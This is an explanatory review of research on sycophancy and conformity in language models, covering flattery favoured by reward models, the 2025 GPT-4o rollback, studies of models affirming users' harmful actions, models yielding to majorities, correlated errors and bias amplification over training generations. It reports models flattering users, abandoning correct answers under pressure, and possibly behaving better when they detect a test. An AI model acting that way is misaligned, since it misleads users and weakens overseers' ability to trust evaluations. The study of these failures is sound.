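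People chose the flattering answer only about half the time, and four reward models chose it about as often or slightly less. On these questions, people's choices showed almost no preference for flattery that a reward model could learn, which is hard to reconcile with the result of Sharma and colleagues. One possible reason is that people dislike obvious flattery but don't mind an answer that quietly shares their view. The sample of 100 pairs is also small enough that a true rate of 60% could easily appear as 50%.

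The reward models matched the overall human rate of choosing the flattering answer, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges each choosing between the answers by coin flip would disagree on 50%, so the reward models had learned little about when people find flattery acceptable.

Language models acting as judges favored flattery much more often, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferring the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Shapira and colleagues take their analysis to support replacing human raters with explicit rules or supervision by other models, but these results weaken the case for using other models. If a judge preferred the agreeing answer 80% of the time in every pair, that answer's reward lead would be about 1.39 points, and the 30% in the earlier example would become 63% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.25. Replacing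 human raters with a model could therefore make sycophancy worse if the model already favors sycophantic answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

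The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

A small change in weights can be enough to do this. OpenAI did not publish its numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.5 points higher than agreeing answers, while user feedback scores agreeing answers 1 point higher. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.2 points lower than corrections overall. If it has 60%, they score 0.1 points higher. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts at 30% agreement, agreement falls to about 5% with the first weighting and rises to 54% with the second.

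OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so thumbs-up data is a likely contributor but not a proven cause. OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a general effect. In its first public statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

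OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. The new model did well on OpenAI's general tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

But that trial was not an independent check, because training had already pushed the model towards winning users' approval. A more flattering model would do well in the trial because of the flaw that the trial needed to catch. OpenAI used users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. It later called the release "the wrong call", said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

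### How often models side with users

Cheng and colleagues measured social approval in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, and several Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole (a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong), and 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as deception or forgery. Another language model classified each reply. The main measure, the action endorsement rate, is the number of replies that explicitly affirmed the user's action divided by the number that either explicitly affirmed it or did not affirm it.

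The headline result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is a difference in percentage points, as the paper's chart shows. The chart's caption gives an average of 48% for advice requests, measured as the difference from the 39% human baseline. The models therefore endorsed the user's action in about 87% of the advice replies that counted, more than twice the human rate. For the Reddit posts, the human baseline was 0%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. News reports have repeated the headline wording, including The Decoder, a technology news site, which wrote "an average of 49 percent more often than humans do". Taken literally, that would mean a rise from the human rate of 39% to about 58%.

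The main measure leaves out the many replies that were neutral or affirmed the user only implicitly. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies entered the calculation. For harmful statements it was 1,432 out of 6,560, so the reported endorsement rate of 47% means that only about a tenth of all replies clearly endorsed the statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that the findings hold up when implicit affirmations are counted as well. Leaving out implicit affirmations also avoided a measurement problem, since two human annotators agreed on only 49% of replies when choosing among four categories, but on 84% when they only had to say whether a reply was explicitly affirming or non-affirming.

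On the Reddit posts, models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers chose only posts where the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong, 2,000 in all, so the human rate is zero by design. Any judge who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would score above zero, and one who flipped a coin would score about 50%. The result shows that models often clear people whom others blame, but the advice requests are better evidence that models lean towards the user.

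### What approval does to people

The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or took the other side, as the community had. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model either to affirm the user or not, and the affirming version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

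Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
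| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are differences between people who received affirming replies and people who received critical ones. In the live conversations, they amount to a 25% increase in participants' belief that they were right and a 10% decrease in their willingness to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After critical replies, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after affirming ones.

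No group received a neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves, and not from approval making them surer. The researchers considered a neutral condition but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments establish that approving rather than objecting makes a difference, but they don't show how far an affirming model moves someone from where they began, or whether the effect lasts.

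Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the two experiments that reported the figure, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. The theory that training on human approval increases sycophancy depends on this preference. If people give higher ratings to replies that make them surer of themselves, and those ratings are used in training, they will push the next model to affirm more.

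Simple warnings don't seem to help much. People trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. A cold, machine-like style made no difference to that judgement either. But people who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected by its approval.

Users may also be poor at spotting the problem. Stanford (2026) reports that participants found affirming and critical AI equally objective. The preprint's one measure of this is that 7% of participants' written comments on the affirming model and 8% of those on the critical model described it as unbiased or objective. So few people mentioned objectivity that this is weak evidence that users can't tell the difference. It is more telling that the affirming model rarely mentioned how the other person in the conflict might see things. A reply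 can sound balanced while leaving out the perspective the user lacked, and a user who doesn't know what is missing has no reason to object.

### When it makes sense to agree

None of this means that a model should resist its users on principle. People often have information that a model lacks, and their disagreement is then evidence.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in an answer, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions says it is wrong. The answer then has only a 37% chance of being right, so the model should change it.

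The question "Are you sure?" can carry some information by itself. If users ask it after 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, it halves the odds that the answer is right, and the model's confidence should fall from 70% to 54%. But if the same user repeats the question without adding anything, the repetition provides little new information. A model that keeps its answer the first time and abandons it the third time is responding to persistence. The error is in how much the model changes its confidence, as it was when models overreacted to contrary advice in the Gemma experiments.

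With social approval it's harder to say what the right response would be. Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, accepts that agreement is a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences, but questions the comparison with human answers. Those answers came largely from highly rated Reddit comments and from advice columnists, who can more easily be blunt because they are addressing strangers. Friends might have been much gentler. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's warning that reducing sycophancy could also reduce the empathy people perceive in these systems.

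Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that the right comparison depends on the AI's role. People use the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Cheng and colleagues defended comparing models with disinterested strangers because people often treat AI as a neutral source. They also pointed out that their results held when they used crowdworkers' judgements instead of Reddit's.

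Whether agreement is a failure depends largely on the model's role. An editor asked to make an argument clearer can reasonably do so without endorsing it. But when someone asks whether they were wrong to leave their rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, as one poster in the study did, making them feel better doesn't answer the question. GPT-4o called that poster's intention to clean up "commendable". On matters of taste, or what someone wants from their own life, the user is usually the best authority, and agreeing with them is hardly a failure.

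A good test of sycophancy also has to penalise needless disagreement. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as the rate of agreement on prompts that express a false belief. A model that disagreed with every prompt would score zero, the best possible result. Only a matching test on true beliefs would show that it had replaced a bias towards agreement with a bias towards disagreement.

### Sycophancy in newer models

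Developers have reduced sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode, at least on their own tests. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on the benchmark results site Wizwand, lists prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, from 30 June 2026, was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's name for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Some of the improvement may have come from a general shift towards disagreement, but the slight rise in these responses, compared with the marked fall in sycophancy, suggests that most of it didn't.

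Sonnet 5 also said more often than earlier models that it might be in a test, which makes its scores harder to interpret. A model that recognises a sycophancy test may behave better in it than it does with ordinary users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) similarly cautions about its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

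Published results for the second half of 2026 measure sycophancy less directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report for the models that most ChatGPT users then received, has no separate section on sycophancy. The closest measure is emotional reliance, which OpenAI tests in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI did not consider the difference statistically significant and saw no increase in replies that broke the policy in trials with real users. A reply can follow the policy and still flatter the user, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the model agrees too readily.

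Developers' tests also differ too much to rank the companies by them. Anthropic, for instance, defines sycophancy as telling users "what they want to hear, rather than what is true and helpful", which covers all three kinds of agreement. A model could improve on a test based on this definition by correcting more factual errors while still taking the user's side in every quarrel. Cheng and colleagues have made their datasets public, so other researchers could run the same test of social approval on current models from every company.

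## How models follow majorities and converge on the same answers

A model that gives way to one user may also give way to a group. Developers often have several copies of a model, or several different models, discuss a question or vote on it, and they tend to trust the answer more when the models agree. But models can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth:

- A model may see what the others answered and move towards the majority answer because it is the majority answer (consensus-seeking).
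- Software may count agreement among separate answers as proof, even though the answers share the same errors.
- Models that have had no contact may give the same answer because their developers trained them on similar text in similar ways.

### Yielding to a visible majority

Experiments on consensus-seeking usually copy a design by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one of the actors gave the right answer.

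Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 reasoning questions and showed them scripted answers from six other participants. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the largest models from five families got wrong an average of 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone. The average rose to 31.3% when the six had been right in earlier rounds. For Llama 3 70B, the figure was 33.9% after one such round and 44.4% after five.

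The highest average "conformity rate" for these five models, 47.2%, is misleading because it measures distrust of the majority. It comes from a version in which the six participants were wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, so a model that got the question wrong had rejected the majority. The clearest result on group size comes from the same version. Llama 3 70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six participants to three, but this is weak evidence of how readily the model follows a group it trusts.

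Some models followed the group almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Qwen2 7B corrected 98.7% of its mistakes when the group was right and abandoned 95.3% of its right answers when the group was wrong. The much larger Qwen2 72B was more selective, with rates of 56.1% and 28.9%.

All of these models are now old, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) reports a cleaner test of group size on six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to show which words it favoured. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

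If the model often produced that word on its own, one participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with almost all of the increase reached by the fifth participant. With ten participants, the share rose by 30 points for a word the model had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models already used, the rise with ten participants ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

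Several words can reasonably fill such a blank, so a model can switch without giving a much worse answer, and the experiment doesn't show that it would abandon a fact it can otherwise state correctly. It does suggest that a majority has the most influence when the model already rates the majority's answer as plausible. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models conform more when they are less certain of their own answer. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports the same pattern when a single user objects. Some of this conformity is sensible, since anyone who is unsure should give more weight to other people's views.

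On questions with a single right answer, models follow a wrong majority less often than Asch's subjects did. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the unanimous wrong answers of seven participants. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% if they reasoned first. The 13.3% average includes one small model at 40.8%, and the other eleven averaged about 11%.

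Labels unrelated to accuracy changed these rates. Without reasoning, models followed the majority 17.4% of the time when the prompt described the participants as AI assistants like themselves, and 11.8% when it described them as human. When the researchers assigned a model to "Group Blue" and the majority to "Group Green", the rate fell to 4.2%. An ally who gave the right answer did not reduce conformity as it had for Asch's subjects. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, an ally from that group made almost no difference, and an ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%.

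### What discussion adds

A model may change its answer just because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again in three separate conditions: without hearing from the others, after seeing their answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

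When the copies reconsidered their answers without seeing each other's, they changed 37% of them. Experiments that count every change as conformity, as Weng and colleagues' did, therefore probably overstate conformity somewhat. Of the answers that stayed the same on reconsideration, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer once the model could see it. Of these changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

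In a further test, the researchers controlled how many of the other four copies were right.

| Correct answers among the other four | Model's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

The model ended up wrong 86% of the time when three of the four were wrong, and right 89% of the time when three were right. Discussion can reinforce a group's majority answer whether or not it is correct, much as a majority-vote reward reinforces a single model's majority answer.

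The copies' initial confidence predicted harmful switches less well than the number of other copies that gave the same wrong answer. This seems to conflict with the finding that uncertain models conform more. One possible explanation is that the copies disagreed on all of these questions, so the model was very certain about few of them.

Discussion improved the group's final decision no more than reconsidering alone did. A majority vote was right on 76.2% of questions before the second round and 77.35% afterwards, whether the copies reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. Reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens. The experiment covers only one round among copies of an older model, and models with different knowledge would have more information to exchange.

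### When votes share their errors

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Suppose five voters are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

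If the five share every error, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the other four votes add nothing.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose each voter is right 75% of the time on seven out of ten questions, but only 25% of the time on the other three, which are trick questions. Each voter's overall accuracy is still 60%.

| | Independent errors | Shared trick questions | Identical errors |
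|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five is right | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| Majority of a very large group is right | nearly 100% | 70% | 60% |
| A unanimous answer from five is right | 88% | 70% | 60% |

With five voters, the trick questions lower the majority's accuracy by only two percentage points. The bigger mistake is to place 88% confidence in a unanimous answer when the right figure is 70%. Adding voters makes this worse on the trick questions, because a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

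*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general condition: if shared causes never push the voters' accuracy below 50% on any kind of question, correlation between voters only slows the majority's approach to the truth. If shared causes sometimes do, some error remains however many voters there are. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar limit from a statistical model calibrated on votes from 28 language models across four tasks.

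A convenient approximation converts N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts by one model with ρ = 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent votes. As N grows, N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. In the trick-question example ρ is about 0.22, so even an enormous group is worth fewer than five independent voters. The formula describes how much the vote share varies by chance, though, and does not give the majority's accuracy directly.

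Repeated samples from one model are especially likely to share errors. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that when GPT-OSS 20B checked altered solutions to mathematics problems, majority voting lowered one of its scores from 76.3% to 32.0%. The paper proposes that voting reinforced a wrong rule the model applied consistently. If the score is ordinary accuracy, this can't fully explain the drop. A right answer can lose a majority vote only where the model gives it no more than half the time, so if the model is right 76.3% of the time on average, majority voting should be right at least 53% of the time. Something else, such as different sampling settings, probably contributed.

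### Different models, same mistakes

Developers often combine models from different companies, hoping that the models will make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

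| Collection | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A group made up of the best model from each company may therefore be less varied than it appears.

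The random baseline is too low, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the errors and the others 15% each. Two models choosing independently would then pick the same wrong option on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the questions they both miss. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes. Accurate models may also agree more because the questions they still miss have unusually tempting wrong options, or because the answer key is wrong.

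A vote among models fails when they share an error, whether the error comes from similar training or from a question with a tempting wrong answer. Shared errors also affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

Shared judgements can affect people too. The researchers simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the difference is legitimate, since unqualified applicants should rank low everywhere, but applicants whom the models wrongly undervalue also have fewer chances to find an employer who disagrees.

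*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate of shared error. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This comparison puts voting at a disadvantage, because the group included weaker models and a user may not know in advance which model is best. But on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right, so voting often missed a right answer that a model had given.

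Shared errors can also be biased in one direction. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) examined four models' answers about the world's writing systems and found 172 questions on which all four gave the same wrong answer. In 75 of these cases, that answer was that a script was used for religion. A user who took the models' agreement as confirmation would become more confident in a stereotype.

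### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models also converge when there is no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between pairs of answers on a scale with a maximum of 1.

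Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began phone-case advertisements with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a page about success. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, which have a similarity of only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72,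 and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the effect is real but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

The ideas in the answers are easier to interpret than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original experiment. "Time is a weaver", which Jiang and colleagues describe as the second main group, appeared in just 3.3% of the original answers. Time isn't a typical example, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

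Neither team compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a common human habit. But a writer who asks several models for a metaphor for time will still mostly get the river, and may take the repetition as a sign that it is a good choice.

### How training suppresses minority answers

Jiang and colleagues did not test what causes the similarity. Shared training text and training on human preferences are both possible causes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research that traced some of the narrowing to typicality bias, which is annotators' preference for familiar text.

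A small taste for the familiar can have a large effect. Suppose annotators' preferences add α × log p to the reward, where p is the probability the reference model gives an answer. The ideal RLHF update multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), so among equally good answers

new probability ∝ p^(1 + α/β)

Suppose the reference model gives the river metaphor a probability of 50% and four others 12.5% each. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the river's share rises to 80%. If α stays at 0.1 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 3 and the share is 94%. The four alternatives lose most of their probability although annotators consider them just as good.

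Reward models may add preferences that human raters don't share. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely among answers of similar quality. Some decline is expected, because correlations tend to fall when the ratings cover a narrower range. Still, if a reward model scores two equally popular answers differently, training can enlarge that difference.

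A language model can lose minority answers even when its reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this preference collapse. In its example, 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B, so an accurate reward model scores A about 0.04 points higher. With no KL penalty, the language model maximizes its reward by giving answer A every time.

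A penalty prevents this but also preserves any imbalance the reference model had. The table shows how often the ideal trained model gives answer A.

| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Reference model gives A 50% | Reference model gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 86% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

With a strong penalty and an even starting point, the model matches people's preferences exactly. If it starts at 10%, the same penalty keeps it close to 10%. A developer could find a value of β that gives 51% on one question, but would have to use the same value on every other question.

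Xiao and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference models usually assigned nearly all of the probability to one of two sampled answers. Longer texts have lower probabilities, and a model can express one opinion in many different texts, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models strongly favored one opinion. Better evidence comes from an earlier study they cite, in which models often assigned more than 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion on a question.

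Matching people's preferences is not always the right goal, either. It makes sense when someone asks for a drink, because a model that suggests coffee 51% of the time and tea 49% serves the public better than one that always suggests coffee. But if 10% of annotators prefer a false answer to a factual question, the model shouldn't give that answer 10% of the time.

### When consensus is worth following

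Agreement is often good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among independently trained models can help select the right answer if their errors differ enough. People rely on consensus for the same reason, and a model that ignored every majority would lose useful information.

Hao and colleagues' results support this. When at least one other copy had the right answer, models that started wrong adopted it about 33% of the time, while models that started right adopted a wrong answer about 24% of the time. These rates are adjusted for how many copies supported each side. The researchers also told the models most likely to switch answers that they should think independently. This prevented both switches to right answers and switches to wrong ones, and accuracy didn't detectably improve.

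A majority deserves more weight when its voters reached their answers more independently. The voters must also be right more often than wrong on the kind of question being asked, which good average accuracy doesn't guarantee. In the trick-question example, a voter with 60% accuracy overall was right only 25% of the time on the questions where the majority failed.

On matters of taste or values, agreement among models isn't evidence that an answer is correct. At best it shows what most people would say, and only if training preserved the range of human opinion.

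## When model outputs become training data

Text written by language models ends up in the training data of later models. Developers include some of it by accident when they collect web pages that people wrote with AI, and some on purpose when they use existing models to generate extra training examples. If today's models mostly compare time to a river, the next ones will be trained on more text that makes the same comparison.

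Over several generations of models, the text they produce can lose quality and variety, and a particular bias, such as a political lean, can grow. Either can happen without the other.

### Losing variety without gaining a lean

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models are trained on model outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which its output hardly resembles the original data.

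The main cause is chance. Suppose 1% of the texts in a collection mention a rare dialect, and a model has learned that share perfectly. If the model generates 100 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the dialect, in which case the successor can't learn about it. Errors also arise when a model is too simple to represent its data or when the training procedure is imperfect.

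If each model in a chain trains only on a fixed number of samples from the one before, chance alone will eventually produce a model that gives the same answer every time. Shumailov and colleagues show that the probability of ending on a particular answer equals that answer's original probability. If the first model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, six in ten such chains end with only A and four in ten with only B. A's average share across many chains is still 60%, so the process doesn't systematically favor either answer. Losing all variety can take a long time. With 100 samples per generation, the chance that two random answers differ halves about every 69 generations.

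The researchers also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, by repeatedly fine-tuning it on generated versions of Wikipedia text. It got worse at predicting real text, but only slightly when each round kept 10% of the original text. By the fifth generation, a passage about medieval church building had turned into one about something translated into more than 100 languages. The researchers generated this text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling one at random. Beam search narrows the output by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from chance.

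### How a 60/40 split becomes 100/0

How a model picks an answer also determines whether an existing majority grows. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of photographs of women in healthcare that don't show whether the woman is a doctor or a nurse. Suppose people have labelled 60% of these photographs "nurse" and 40% "doctor", and a model learns from the labels.

If the model samples its labels, it labels about 60% of new photographs "nurse", so its successor's training data has the same split on average. If it always chooses the more likely label, it labels every woman a nurse, and the split becomes 100/0 in one generation. A developer could easily prefer the second method because it is more accurate. Always choosing "nurse" is right 60% of the time, while sampling is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

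Sampling at a temperature below 1 falls between the two. At temperature T, the odds of the likelier label become

new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

The table shows the average share of "nurse" labels if each model learns its data perfectly and trains only on labels from the model before it.

| Generation | Ordinary sampling | Sampling at temperature 0.8 | Always the likelier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 60% | 60% | 60% |
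| 1 | 60% | 62% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 100% |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 barely changes the first generation, but after ten generations the minority label has almost disappeared. Post-training can have a similar effect even at a temperature of 1, because RLHF with a weak KL penalty turns a small preference into near-certainty. Text from a chat model is therefore riskier to train on than samples from a base model whose output distribution matches its training data.

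### A limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if a model's outputs always have nearly the same bias as its training data. Let δ be the largest possible difference between the two. In each round, people add m new examples to the data and the current model adds k. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset gets larger, the model's expected bias never differs from that of the original human data by more than

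(m + k) / m × δ

The formula describes where the loop settles in the worst case. Suppose the training data has become d percentage points more biased than the human examples. The model adds δ, so its own labels are d + δ points too biased. In the long run these labels make up k/(m + k) of the data, which means that

d = k / (m + k) × (d + δ)

and therefore d = (k/m) × δ. Adding the model's own error δ gives the bound.

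If δ is 2 points, the bias can grow by at most 4 points when people supply half of the new examples, and by at most 10 when they supply a fifth. A perfect sampler has a δ of zero, so its bias doesn't grow on average. A model that always chooses the more likely label in the 60/40 case has a δ of at least 40 points, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. If people supply a fifth of the new labels in that case, the dataset drifts towards 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100% = 92% "nurse", while the model outputs "nurse" every time.

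Taori and Hashimoto tested the idea by having a small GPT-2 model complete sentences, with the model supplying 80% of the new data. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. With sampling that excluded the least likely tokens, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theorem's bound. The theorem could still be correct, because the researchers estimated δ from the first model's outputs, and that estimate can be too low.

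The loop can also make a model's output less harmful. In the same experiment, 23% of the human-written completions were toxic, compared with 14.5% of those from the first model. With beam search, the figure fell to 11.5% over later rounds. The model started out less toxic than its data, and feedback widened that difference.

In an image-labelling experiment, gender bias grew in opposite directions for different activities. For activities that the data associated mostly with women, 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97%. For activities associated with men, the labels became more male, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

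Rising accuracy can also hide a growing bias. In an experiment on recognising animals and objects, feedback slightly increased a bias towards the label "dog", but overall accuracy improved because the training set kept growing.

### Political lean in GPT-2

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked political lean across ten generations of GPT-2, by then an old model. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote its own version of every article, the next model was trained on those versions, and so on. A separate classifier judged the lean of each generated article.

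After training on the balanced human articles, GPT-2 produced right-leaning text 53.7% of the time. This share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so most of the growth replaced left-leaning text.

Collapse and bias occurred together in this run. By the tenth generation, an article about Donald Trump's immigration policy consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of leaning right. Such text probably has no political lean, so the figures for later generations mean less than those for earlier ones. The model always generated text deterministically, so the experiment doesn't show whether sampling would have limited the drift.

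To separate the two problems, Wang, Wu and colleagues ran another chain that started with only centrist articles and kept 10% of the human articles in every round. Text quality held up, but the centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They take this as evidence that bias can grow without collapse.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human articles in every round were all centrist. Suppose each model reproduced its training data perfectly, and a tenth of that data was always centrist human text. The centrist share after ten rounds would be

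1 − (1 − 0.729) × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.906

or about 91%, slightly more than the researchers observed. The model may simply have been learning what the human articles kept teaching it. The chain does show that good text quality is no guarantee against a growing lean.

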